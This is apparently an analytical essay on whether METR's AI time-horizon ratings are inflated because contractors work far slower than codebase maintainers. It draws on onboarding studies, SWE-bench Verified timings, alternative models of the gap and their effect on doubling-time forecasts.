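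The developers in Xia's study spent nearly half of their understanding time in a web browser, and 43% of the web pages in a sample had been opened to search for solutions to technical problems. Much of this reading concerns general technology, so an outsider who knows the technology may get through it faster than a maintainer who doesn't. A language model can now often replace this kind of reading, so a study today might find a smaller share of time spent in the browser, although understanding the project's own code would still take time.

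### How long do newcomers take to catch up?

Kwa and colleagues note that junior software engineers at companies often need weeks of onboarding (the period in which a new employee learns the job) before they contribute anything of economic value. For onboarding in general, they cite a range of a few weeks to more than a year. Few researchers have measured how long onboarding takes, and those few define its end differently.

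Rastogi and colleagues used Microsoft's version control records for releases of products such as Windows, Office and Bing between 2009 and 2014. For each new hire, they measured the time until the first check-in (the first change to enter the main version of the product) and the time until the new hire matched the average existing employee in how often they checked in changes and how many lines and files they changed.

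Microsoft's confidentiality rules kept the units of time out of the study, so we don't know how many weeks either milestone took. But we do know that the slowest new hire took about 10 to 25 times as long as the typical one to make a first check-in. Product group had no significant effect. A first check-in is also a weak sign of knowing a codebase, since someone can make a small correction under guidance without understanding much of the surrounding code.

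Matching the average employee is a better sign, but it doesn't show that someone knows the code as well as a maintainer. Rastogi and colleagues counted people who had transferred from other parts of Microsoft as existing employees, so the average included some people who were new to the code. Someone who reaches the average has "ramped up" in the study's terms, but may still take several times as long to work on a file as the person who has maintained it for years.

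In long-term records of completed tasks from three small and medium-sized projects, the number of tasks a developer finished per month rose at first and levelled off within a few months. On a large project this took up to 12 months. But developers who had been there longer got work that mattered more to customers and to the rest of the system, and the importance of their tasks rose roughly linearly over the three years of records. Productivity adjusted for task difficulty also kept rising for all three years. Counting finished tasks therefore makes learning look shorter than it is, because people move on to harder work as soon as they can do the easy work quickly.

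For small fixes like METR's, the shorter durations are probably the relevant ones. After a few months of working in METR's analysis repository, a contractor would likely lose most of the disadvantage on a job like adding a missing folder. Further years of learning matter more for deciding how the pipeline should change.

Newcomers do much of this learning while doing real work. Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 Microsoft developers moving into a new team and 15 managers receiving a new developer, and found that most of onboarding consists of engineering tasks such as fixing bugs and building small features. These tasks are much like METR's issues, which fits Albanie's view that the contractors' extra time was mostly onboarding.

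Newcomers learn a project faster with help from other people. In *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues studied 18 newcomers on 18 projects, and Rastogi and colleagues cite that work for the importance of a mentor and good documentation. Rastogi and colleagues also surveyed 411 Microsoft developers who had been at the company for 6 to 13 months. Of the 405 who answered a question on documentation, 267 said that a lack of it had lengthened the time to their first check-in. Another 75 said that a lack of it had shortened the time, which is hard to believe, and some of them may have misread the question. Having a mentor, already knowing the required skills and asking questions without being prompted all helped.

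DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time* reports similar obstacles from Google's survey of its own developers. The three biggest were learning a new technology, poor or missing documentation, and finding someone with the right expertise. A maintainer who doesn't know the answer usually knows whom to ask.

None of this work shows how much slower than a maintainer a newcomer is after a day, a week or a month. *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (1998), an early and often-cited case study, is based on interviews with four newcomers. It compares joining a team to immigrating, which means learning a job, local customs and sometimes a language, and it identifies seven patterns in how newcomers settle in. The study is useful for deciding what to measure, but it doesn't report times for the same task before and after a newcomer settles in.

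AI assistants make it harder to say how long learning takes, because they can help people change code that they haven't learned. *Faster but Not Wiser* reports that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, improved people's performance on existing codebases without a matching improvement in their understanding of the code. An outsider with such a tool may finish an issue sooner but still have almost as much to learn when starting the next one. Speed on one issue would then be a poor sign of how close that person is to becoming a maintainer.

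### Which kind of knowledge does each study measure?

A maintainer differs from a contractor in more than familiarity with the code. She may be a better programmer in general, know the domain (the trade or science that the software serves), or have written the faulty lines herself. The mix of these differences varies from study to study.

| Study | People | What the result reflects |
|---|---|---|
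| Kwa and colleagues | Contractors and maintainers, four issues done by both | Familiarity with the codebase and its tools, probably mixed with skill, domain knowledge and authorship |
| Xia and colleagues | 78 developers grouped by years in the profession | General and domain experience among people already on their projects |
| Rastogi and colleagues | New hires and existing employees in eight product groups | Familiarity with a company and a codebase together, and for graduates also a first job |
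| Ju and colleagues | 32 developers changing teams within Microsoft | Learning a new team's code and habits, with the company already familiar |

Xia's comparison by experience is the best available hint of how much general experience speeds up developers. Developers with less than three years of experience spent 66% of their time on understanding, those with three to five years 56%, and those with more than five years 44%. If a junior and a senior developer did the same job and took equally long on everything except understanding, the junior would need about 1.65 times as long overall. This figure is only a rough guide, because juniors are probably slower at the rest too and may get easier jobs. But METR's smallest slowdown was more than three times as large, and its contractors averaged about five years of experience. Years of experience are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap,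 though differences in talent could explain some of it.

Domain experience is part of that 1.65. The two companies tend to give developers successive projects in the same domain, and one interviewee had worked on five financial systems. Another, with more than seven years and 20 projects, said he could tell from a requirements document how the code would look, because most of his projects were similar. He said he would still spend a lot of time understanding an unfamiliar kind of project. So a developer who is new to a codebase can still have a good idea of what is in it.

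A maintainer can be familiar with a codebase without having written the code being changed. The person who wrote a function knows, until she forgets, why it looks strange and which simpler version failed. A colleague who works on nearby code knows only what the function does. METR's times don't separate these two levels of knowledge. If the maintainers wrote the code that their issues concerned, which is quite likely in a small internal repository, then the 5-minute times are for people working on their own code, and another employee on the same team might need longer.

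A repository's history offers an easy way to tell authors from other insiders, because it records who created each file, how often each person has changed it and how many changes others have made since. A score based on these counts would be high for a developer who wrote a file and recently edited it, and would fall as colleagues rewrote it. Rastogi and colleagues similarly treat the number of files a new hire has changed as a sign of how many that person understands. But edit counts miss a good deal. Someone who has reviewed every change to a file for years may know it better than its author without ever having edited it, and the repository doesn't record the reading that fills more than half of a developer's day. METR could still record such a score alongside each maintainer's time with very little work, and see whether the people with the most edits are also the fastest.

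Organisations therefore also contain many people who are neither maintainers nor outsiders. New hires made up as much as 49% of the developers in one of the eight Microsoft groups. Xia and colleagues cite turnover of 20 to 35% at IT companies, and one of their interviewees complained that people on his project kept leaving for newer ones, so whoever fixed the next bug had to work out the code again. At such a company, the person who picks up an issue may know the tools and conventions but have never opened the relevant file. That person's slowdown relative to a maintainer lies somewhere between a factor of 1 and the factor of 5 to 18 that METR's contractors showed.

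## Does the gap shrink as tasks get longer?

METR's four comparisons cover only issues that took a maintainer 20 minutes or less. On a five-minute fix, an hour spent learning how a pipeline works makes an outsider many times slower. The same hour would hardly matter on a job that takes a maintainer two weeks. If the slowdown shrinks in this way, the factor of 5 to 18 applies only to small jobs, not to the much larger ones that today's agents can do. But outsiders may also have to learn more for bigger jobs, which would make the slowdown shrink more slowly as tasks get longer.

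Kwa and colleagues collected one other relevant set of human times, from SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer with a few hours' experience of the codebase.

### Estimates and measured times on SWE-bench Verified

The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from large open-source repositories such as matplotlib, which draws charts, and Django, which is used to build websites. Contractors read each issue and estimated which of four time ranges the fix would fall into. Nobody timed a maintainer, or an engineer of the kind the estimates assume.

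Kwa and colleagues reduced each range to the geometric mean of its two ends. They then had their own baseliners attempt six of the issues, which produced seven baselines.

| Annotators' range | Value assigned | Issues timed | Baseliners' times | Average | Average ÷ assigned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 4 | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes | 32.9 minutes | 8.4 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0 | – | – | – |
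| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 2 | 2 to 3 hours | 131.6 minutes | 1.1 |
| Over 4 hours | 480 minutes | 0 | – | – | – |

A footnote in METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offers an explanation. The annotators' time estimates leave out getting familiar with the codebase, which takes a large share of the total time on a short task and a small share on a long one.

The explanation is plausible, but the factor of 8.4 is shaky. It relies on an estimate of 3.9 minutes, which is the geometric mean of 1 and 15 and so depends on the choice of one minute as the bottom of the range. If a familiar engineer would have needed ten minutes for each of the four short issues, still within the annotators' range, the factor would be 3.3. One baseliner who was unfamiliar with the codebase finished in 8 minutes.

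Errors in the estimates would also produce some of this pattern even if familiarity made no difference. If the annotators often guessed wrong by a large factor in either direction, the shortest range would contain many underestimated issues and few overestimated ones, because there is no shorter range for those to come from. Issues in the shortest range would then take longer than their label on average, while in the middle of the scale the two kinds of error would roughly cancel.

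The short issues also show that an outsider can fix one thing in a codebase without learning all of it. The annotators assumed "a few hours" of familiarisation on top of the task. If the baseliners had needed all of that, each short issue would have taken them well over two hours, but the slowest took 84 minutes. This suggests that familiarisation time depends on how much of the code a task involves.

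Kwa and colleagues also computed time horizons from the SWE-bench results of six models, using the assigned values as task lengths.

| Model | Horizon on METR's suite (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
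| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 | 16.9 | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 0.8 |

For the two weakest models, the horizon on SWE-bench Verified is seven to eight times shorter than on Kwa and colleagues' own suite, about the factor by which baseliners exceeded the assigned time on short issues. For o1 the two horizons are similar. Time spent learning the codebase would produce this trend if it mattered mainly on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues think it is part of the reason that horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite.

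The trend isn't smooth, since GPT-4o has a lower ratio than the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more capable. The horizons of 0.8 and 1.2 minutes are extrapolations, because no issue in the benchmark is assigned a time below 3.9 minutes. The issues are also public, so some models may have seen the solutions in training.

### Three models of the gap

Let m be a maintainer's time on a task and c a contractor's time on the same task, both in minutes. The slowdown is c/m. It could change with length in at least three ways:

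- **Constant ratio:** c = k × m. The contractor is slower at everything by the same factor, so the slowdown is k at any length.
- **Fixed entry cost:** c = m + E. The contractor spends E minutes getting started and then works as fast as the maintainer. The slowdown is 1 + E/m, which falls towards 1 as tasks get longer.
- **Growing entry cost:** c = m + a + b × m. The contractor spends a minutes getting started, then b extra minutes learning for every minute of the maintainer's work, because larger tasks touch more of the code. The slowdown is 1 + b + a/m, which falls but levels off at 1 + b.

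In METR's four pairs, the contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, or 80 minutes on average. The largest difference is less than 1.5 times the smallest, whereas the largest ratio of contractor time to maintainer time is more than three times the smallest. Adding a fixed 80 minutes to the maintainer's time therefore fits well. For the three issues that maintainers finished in five minutes, this gives 85 minutes, and contractors took 69, 81 and 93. For Issue 8, it gives 100 minutes, and the contractor took 113.

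Three of the four maintainer times are rounded to five minutes, so only the Issue 8 pair can show whether the gap changes with task length. If outsiders always took 12 times as long as maintainers, the contractor would have needed four hours for that issue. The contractor stopped at 113 minutes with the work unfinished, and might well have needed that long.

Outsiders' extra time averaged 76 minutes for the five-minute issues and 93 minutes for the 20-minute one, so 15 more minutes of maintainer work came with 17 more minutes of extra time. If the extra time is a fixed a minutes plus b minutes per minute of maintainer work, then b is 1.13 and a is about 70. This model necessarily fits both averages exactly, because it has two adjustable numbers.

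The table extends the three formulas to longer tasks. METR has published no such predictions. The table's predictions are simple arithmetic on four pairs of times, and every row after the second is an extrapolation.

| Maintainer's time | Constant ratio (k = 12) | Fixed entry cost (E = 80) | Growing entry cost (a = 70, b = 1.13) | Contractors' measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 85 minutes | 81 minutes | 69, 81 and 93 minutes |
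| 20 minutes | 4 hours | 100 minutes | 113 minutes | 113 minutes, not finished |
| 235 minutes (Issue 9, part 1) | 47 hours | 5.3 hours | 9.5 hours | none |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2,004 hours | 168 hours | 357 hours | none |

With the unrounded average slowdown of 12.4, the constant-ratio formula predicts 48.5 hours for Issue 9. With or without rounding, the formulas that fit the short issues about equally well give predictions that differ by a factor of nine on a job that takes a maintainer half a day.

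A constant ratio of 12 cannot hold at every task length. In the last row, it implies that a newcomer would need a year of full-time work to do what a maintainer does in a month, but most newcomers would know the codebase well before the year was up. If an outsider needs time L to become as fast as a maintainer, they could spend L learning and then do the task in the maintainer's time m. Their total time c is therefore at most L + m, and the slowdown c/m is at most 1 + L/m. If L is three months, the slowdown is at most 4 on a task that takes a maintainer one month, and at most 1.25 on a task that takes a maintainer one year.

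For shorter tasks, this limit is too loose to be useful. With the same L, it allows a 43-fold slowdown or so on a 12-hour task, far more than anyone has measured. The limit implies that the gap must shrink once tasks are long compared with onboarding, but we need measurements to know how fast it shrinks between an hour and a few weeks. The limit also assumes that the outsider can catch up completely. If METR's maintainers are better programmers than its contractors, the part of the gap due to skill would remain at any task length.

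If the annotators' estimates are roughly right, the SWE-bench times are stronger evidence against a constant ratio than the four pairs are. At a constant ratio of 8.4, the issues estimated at one to four hours would have taken baseliners about 17 hours, but they took two to three. A fixed amount of added time fits the times much better. Baseliners exceeded the assigned value by 29 minutes on the short issues, and adding 29 minutes to the 120 assigned to the longer issues gives 149, fairly close to the 132 they needed.

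The fixed startup time varies. It was about 80 minutes in METR's own repository and 29 on SWE-bench, where the imagined engineer knows less than a maintainer and the issues are better specified. Many tasks in METR's main suite take contractors less than 80 minutes in total, so the startup time for those tasks must also be below 80 minutes.

Some of the extra work outsiders do also seems to grow in proportion to the length of the task. For example, METR's baseliners spent a quarter or more of their time remembering things. If that share stayed the same on very long tasks and a maintainer could avoid that work, the outsider would still take at least a third longer. That is much less than the 113% from the growing-cost formula, which depends entirely on one unfinished attempt.

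The gap on long tasks probably looks smaller than it is, because only successful attempts count towards a task's rating. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, but Kwa and colleagues found that the baseliners' 50% time horizon was about 1.5 hours, using the same curve fit as for the AI models. The researchers think this is too low, because the pay scheme rewarded giving up early. Still, even if outsiders need only a fixed amount of extra time to learn the codebase, part 1 of Issue 9 would take them more than five hours, so many contractors would probably not finish it.

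### How much is context worth on a month-long task?

Forecasts have already used the four pairs. Steve Newman, a software engineer, had earlier proposed on LessWrong that AI coding assistants be judged by how long a task takes a reasonably skilled engineer who already knows the subject and the codebase. After METR's paper came out, he argued that its contractors were like new hires on their first day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and Newman thought someone who knew the code might do a 50-minute task in 3 to 10 minutes.

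He then applied the same discount to future models. He took 10x as a typical slowdown and multiplied it by 5, because time horizons at 80% success are about a fifth as long as at 50%. The resulting factor of 50 equals 5.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that delays the point at which AI can do month-long tasks for insiders by 40 months, 23 of which come from the slowdown.

A commenter under the post objected to applying the same slowdown to longer tasks, arguing that the factor of 5 to 18 comes from using months of accumulated context on a job of ten minutes or an hour. The commenter estimated that if a job took a maintainer a month, an outsider would typically need two months, or perhaps six in an especially tricky field. For example, already knowing the codebase might make someone two to four times faster at adding an optimisation pass to LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building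 compilers, and on some tasks it might hardly help at all. The commenter therefore allowed for about one extra doubling of the time horizon, or seven months.

The limit of 1 + L/m supports the reply. If newcomers need one to three months to learn a codebase, the slowdown on a one-month task is at most 2 to 4. But in the reply's own worst case, a one-month job takes a newcomer six months, a slowdown of 6, which is slightly more than METR found on Issue 8. So the reply is strongest for ordinary codebases and has little bearing on fields where newcomers need half a year to become useful.

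Newman agreed that the gap should narrow on longer tasks, and that discounting the multiplier might be the right way to project forward. He still thought that horizons of 50 or 90 minutes needed a large correction. He also saw that a narrowing gap would affect comparisons between tasks. Take two tasks that last an outsider 10 and 20 minutes, and suppose that 8 minutes of each go on getting oriented. An insider would need 2 and 12 minutes, so the second task is twice as long for one person and six times as long for the other. (The 8 minutes are an illustration.)

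Newman suggested that the ratio might also stay high because people don't have time to absorb much of a codebase in tasks of 1 to 64 minutes. The benefit of learning on the job would then appear only on longer tasks. The baseliners on SWE-bench's longer issues are slight evidence against this, since they kept close to the estimates for a familiar engineer within two or three hours.

A more serious difficulty is that long jobs differ in kind from short ones. Albanie expects tasks that need a lot of context to be more common at greater lengths. A maintainer might spend five minutes adding a missing folder, but a month redesigning how the whole pipeline stores its results, which requires knowing who uses the results, what was wrong with earlier designs and which parts other people are about to change. If he is right, the extra time outsiders need to learn the codebase grows with the job, and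 a fixed estimate that fits METR's small issues will be too low for large ones.

Kwa and colleagues picked one month as a milestone for AI partly because new hires begin to complete onboarding and produce something of value at around that point. They reason that an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to acquire context as an employee does. This treats learning the codebase as part of the task, so on a month-long task, low-context and high-context people differ only in where they start.

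Slowdowns on month-long tasks are also hard to define. In its January note, METR points out that most such work involves collaboration, while every task in its suite is self-contained. A newcomer who can ask a colleague three questions a day will finish much sooner than one who has to work everything out from the code, so we can't give a single figure for the slowdown without deciding how much help counts as normal.

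METR has little data on long tasks of any kind. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Researchers who estimate times for longer tasks have to guess how long an outsider would need to learn the codebase as well as how long the work itself would take. If they leave out the learning time, their estimates will be close to maintainers' times, and the suite would then use contractor times for short tasks and roughly maintainer times for long ones. Nobody has checked whether this happens, but the January note reports a related worry from Tom Cunningham, also at METR, that a systematic error in the ratings of long tasks could distort how much AI progress seemed to accelerate in 2025.

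A single contractor's attempt at part 1 of Issue 9 would be a useful test of whether the ratio is constant. METR estimates that 80% of attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, so if the true length were 47 hours, as a constant ratio implies, only about one contractor in ten would finish in under 16. A finish that fast would be fairly strong evidence against a constant ratio. Sixteen hours of work would cost about $2,300 at the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use for a Google engineer. Distinguishing a fixed entry time (5.3 hours) from a growing one (9.5 hours) would take many attempts or several long issues.

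### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

On short tasks, there is much more data on AI models than on people. Nguyen and Fithian used it to show that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. They first estimate how hard each task is for AI from the models' passes and failures. The chance that model j solves task i depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty θ:

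log(p / (1 − p)) = α_j − β × θ_i

The difficulty θ is a function f(log T) of human time T, plus terms for the task's family and the individual task. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allow f to be any smooth curve that never falls, use the same f for all the models, and estimate its shape from the data.

They tested the curve by fitting it to four fifths of the 79 task families and predicting results on the rest, repeating this with different splits until they had predicted every family. Their models were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, for which the flat stretch matters most.

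Nguyen and Fithian don't say why the curve flattens. They take the human times as valid, including the 29% that experts assigned because METR had no usable measurement. The time outsiders need to learn a codebase could explain the flattening, but neither Nguyen and Fithian nor METR has tested this interpretation.

Suppose the rated time of a task is T = w + E, where w is the work that is also hard for an agent and E is the time the baseliner spends learning things the agent already knows or doesn't need. If E were the same for every task, the curve would steepen instead of flattening. With E at 5 minutes, a 6-minute task contains 1 minute of work and a 10-minute task contains 5. Difficulty for AI would rise unusually steeply just above 5 minutes, for the same reason that Newman's 10-minute and 20-minute tasks can be so different for an insider.

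A flat stretch can occur only if start-up time varies from task to task. For example, three tasks might each contain 3 minutes of real work. A baseliner who knows the tools needs 1 extra minute on the first, spends 7 minutes looking up an unfamiliar program on the second, and spends 22 minutes working out the instructions on the third. The tasks are then rated at 4, 10 and 25 minutes, but all three would be about equally hard for an agent that is already familiar with the program and reads instructions in seconds.

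METR's recordings lend this some support, since reading instructions and submitting took between a quarter and three quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. If they took a quarter of a 5-minute task and three quarters of a 15-minute task, both tasks would contain 3.75 minutes of other work. The flat stretch also starts and ends in plausible places. The SWAA tasks lie below it, and their times exclude reading the general instructions. On tasks of several hours, a few minutes of orientation make little difference to the rating.

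However, orientation time is unlikely to explain the whole stretch. For a 30-minute task to contain no more real work than that 5-minute one, orientation would have to take up about 88% of the time, more than METR saw even on much shorter tasks. The overhead would also have to rise steadily with the rating, but METR reports only its range.

Some of the rest could come from how METR assembled its suite. METR's employees timed the single-step SWAA tasks and contractors timed the longer ones, with few tasks between the two groups. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in the models' success rates between these groups. The people, timing method and type of task all change near the lower end of the flat stretch, which could bend the curve there even if the time people need to get started on HCAST tasks had no effect.

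METR could test the explanation with its existing recordings by measuring how much of each baseline on the 2-to-30-minute tasks was spent on instructions, submission and looking up tools, subtracting that time, and fitting the curve again. If variation in this overhead causes the flat stretch, that stretch should become steeper. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than those in the current suite could add new flat or steep stretches, and that checks on a straight-line fit would not reveal them. Such a stretch is quite likely if overhead varies as widely on week-long tasks as it seems to on short ones.

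## Does the gap inflate measured AI time horizons, and by how much?

The gap between contractors and maintainers could make time horizons misleading in two ways. METR's ratings could be too long for its own tasks, so that a person with the right background would finish a task rated at two hours in 90 minutes. Or the ratings could be right for those tasks but a poor guide to an employee's job, because a model that completes tasks that take a newcomer two hours may fail at jobs that take an experienced employee two hours. METR's finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers is mostly relevant to the second problem, although critics have cited it as evidence of the first. The evidence on the ratings themselves points to a much smaller error.

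### Are the ratings too long for METR's own tasks?

Most tasks in the suite have no maintainer, unlike the issues behind the factor of 5 to 18. For example, the HCAST script that converts data between two formats is the whole project, so nobody has spent months on it and there is no insider's time to compare with METR's rating of 56 minutes. It makes sense to compare outsiders with maintainers only on the few tasks set inside real codebases, such as the PyTorch bug.

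The 50 recordings that METR's staff reviewed are better evidence about the suite because they show people working on its own tasks. Baseliners spent a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things. If someone who used the tools every day could skip that quarter and otherwise worked at the same speed, the ratings would be about a third too long, and correcting them would lower every horizon by about a quarter. An expert who had never seen the task would still have to read the instructions and work out how to submit.

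On its measurements page, METR compares its baseliners to new hires and freelancers and agrees that its ratings likely overestimate how long an expert would take. It adds that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of a high-context professional's day-to-day work.

A reduction of a quarter is no larger than the effect of some of METR's other choices. In its March note on modelling, METR found that different shapes for the success curve could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR's use of highly skilled baseliners and its exclusion of failed attempts push horizons down rather than up, by making the ratings shorter. Counting the failures, as ErnestScribbler did, raises horizons by roughly enough to cancel a reduction of a quarter.

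### How an error in the ratings changes horizons and doubling times

Let c be a contractor's time on a task, which is METR's rating, and m an insider's time on the same task. In METR's formula, a model's chance of success depends on log h − log c, where h is its horizon. If contractors take k times as long as insiders on every task, then c = k × m and

log h − log c = log(h/k) − log m

The same passes and failures therefore give a horizon of h/k in insiders' time. Dividing every model's horizon by k doesn't change the doubling time. For example, if three models released four months apart have horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours, then with k = 5 their horizons in insiders' time are 24, 48 and 96 minutes, which still double every four months.

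The doubling time does change if the slowdown depends on the length of the task. A simple way to write this is

log c = q + d × log m

where q is a constant and d is the rate at which contractors' times grow relative to insiders'. If d is 1, the slowdown is the same at every length. If d is below 1, it shrinks as tasks get longer. With d = 0.5, a job that takes an insider four times as long takes a contractor only twice as long. Putting this into METR's formula gives

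log h − log c = d × [(log h − q)/d − log m]

The logarithm of the horizon in insiders' time is therefore (log h − q)/d. When h doubles, the horizon in insiders' time is multiplied by 2^(1/d), which is 4 when d = 0.5, so its doubling time is d times METR's. A gap that narrows on longer tasks makes horizons too long, but it also makes progress look slower than it would if METR had timed insiders.

Switching from contractors' times to insiders' times also changes the fitted slope, from β to d × β. If β = 1 and d = 0.5, a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon on contractors' times but a sixteenth on insiders' times.

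Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon as the human time at which a model's success curve crosses a given probability. Under that definition, any rule that converts contractors' times into insiders' times and keeps the tasks in the same order also converts the horizons, even if the relation between the two sets of times isn't a straight line in logarithms. For example, if contractors need E extra minutes on every task, a horizon of h minutes in contractors' time becomes h − E in insiders' time.

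If E is 80 minutes, a horizon that rises from two to four hours on contractors' times rises from 40 to 160 minutes on insiders' times, which is two doublings instead of one. A rise from 16 to 32 hours becomes a rise from 14.7 to 30.7 hours, barely more than one doubling. A fixed 80-minute addition would therefore have distorted the trend badly in early 2025, when the best models had horizons of an hour or two, but it would hardly matter for models released now.

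### SWE-bench Verified as an example

SWE-bench Verified offers a rough test of the formula, because its time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code a little. Between the short and the long issues that METR timed, the assigned times rose about 31-fold, from 3.9 to 120 minutes, but the baseliners' times rose only 4-fold, from 32.9 to 131.6 minutes, so

d = log 4 / log 31 ≈ 0.4

On METR's own suite, the time horizon of 2024 models doubled every 143 days. Multiplying that by 0.4 predicts a doubling time of about 58 days on SWE-bench Verified, fairly close to the roughly 70 days that Kwa and colleagues observed. This is only an illustration based on METR's numbers, but it suggests that the choice of reference person could account for most or all of the difference between the two trends.

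The value of d is very uncertain, though, because it depends on only seven baselines and on the 3.9 minutes assigned to the shortest range. Assigning that range ten minutes instead would make d 0.56 and the predicted doubling time 80 days.

A good prediction also wouldn't show that familiarity is the cause. The formula uses only the relation between the two sets of times, and the annotators' guessing errors, described earlier, can produce the same relation.

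Other differences between the benchmarks could also shorten the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified. Newer models may have seen more of its public issues in training, and AI companies have had a strong incentive to train for a benchmark they all report. Five of the six models Kwa and colleagues compared also had horizons between 6 and 29 minutes on METR's suite. That range is inside the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found, where a small gain in ability can produce a large gain in the horizon. The 143-day figure may therefore be a poor baseline to multiply by any factor.

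### METR's current estimates

In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also changed 53 tasks, revising the human time for 26 of them. The table combines some of the Time Horizon 1.1 estimates with later ones. Cotra reported the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in March. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits it to the news site The Information.

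| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | – |

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements page and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses a new suite with much longer tasks.

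The January update gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. According to Faisal, the November update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The three figures cover different models and tasks, so they don't show whether progress sped up or slowed during the year.

The January update also shows how much the choice of tasks affects the estimates. With the old suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 165 days. The update lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

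### What does a 16-hour horizon mean for an insider?

The longest horizon that METR considered reliable on its 228-task suite is 16 hours. The next table converts this horizon into insiders' time using the three models of the gap from the previous section, with the same rough values from METR's four pairs of times. The last column shows how long after reaching a 16-hour horizon in contractors' time the best models would reach one in insiders' time, assuming that horizons double every 3.6 months.

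| Assumption | Horizon in insiders' time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders skip only the quarter of the time that baseliners spend remembering things | 12 hours | 1.5 months |
| Contractors always take 5 times as long | 3.2 hours | 8 months |
| Contractors always take 12 times as long | 80 minutes | 13 months |
| Contractors always take 18.6 times as long | 52 minutes | 15 months |
| Contractors need 70 extra minutes, plus 1.13 extra minutes per minute of an insider's work | 7 hours | about 4 months |
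| Contractors need 80 extra minutes on any task | 14.7 hours | 2 weeks |

The delay is 3.6 months times the number of doublings the models still need, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two horizons. A fivefold slowdown is 2.3 doublings, or about 8 months. Under the assumptions in which outsiders need a fixed amount of extra time, the delay would be slightly shorter than this, because the gap shrinks as the horizon grows.

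The rows with a constant ratio are the least believable for a task this long. A ratio of 18.6 would mean that a competent contractor needs two working days for a job that takes an insider 52 minutes. The last two rows fit the timings on the longer SWE-bench issues better, so a 16-hour horizon probably corresponds to 7 to 15 hours of an insider's work, at least in codebases of ordinary difficulty. This range is based on very few timings, and it would be too high if longer jobs need much more context than short ones, as Albanie suspects.

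A large correction is still reasonable for short jobs. A fix that takes a maintainer five minutes may take a contractor 80 or 90, so it isn't necessarily trivial for a model with a horizon of several hours. Models with horizons of about 12 hours should do well on both five-minute and 90-minute tasks, so for them the difference matters mostly when a failure would have serious consequences.

Because progress is faster, any given slowdown now causes a shorter delay. Newman's tenfold slowdown would have caused a delay of 23 months at the 2025 rate, but now causes one of 12 months.

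The slowdown is probably smaller still on month-long work. If newcomers need one to three months to learn a codebase, the limit worked out earlier for a one-month job is a factor of two to four. That equals one or two doublings, or a delay of 3.6 to 7 months. The current trend would take the best models from a work week to a working month of 167 hours around the middle of 2027, and to insiders' month-long jobs between late 2027 and early 2028. The trend METR first published pointed to 2030 for month-long tasks on contractors' time, so the change in the doubling time has affected this forecast more than the choice of reference person.

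All of these conversions assume that an agent finds a job about as hard as a contractor does, because both are new to the code. METR's small experiment on its own issues supports that assumption only weakly. The correction would be smaller for agents that learn a codebase faster than people do.

### The critics and METR's replies

According to the red-team critique described earlier, METR's ratings are acceptable as times for newcomers, but newcomers are the wrong people to time. METR largely concedes the point in its January note on the limitations of time horizons, which lists low context among the ways its benchmarks differ from real work.

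Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the ratings are so inflated that METR's results support no meaningful conclusion. The essay, published by the AI newsletter Transformer, relies partly on the factor of 5 to 18 and partly on the recordings. Witkin supposes that Opus 4.5 can sometimes complete a task that takes a typical baseliner five hours but takes an engineer with more relevant expertise only one. Calling this a five-hour task "for humans" would then exaggerate how well the model could replace an engineer.

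That example is a fair warning to employers, but it doesn't show that the suite's ratings are five times too long, because METR measured the large slowdowns on issues outside the suite.

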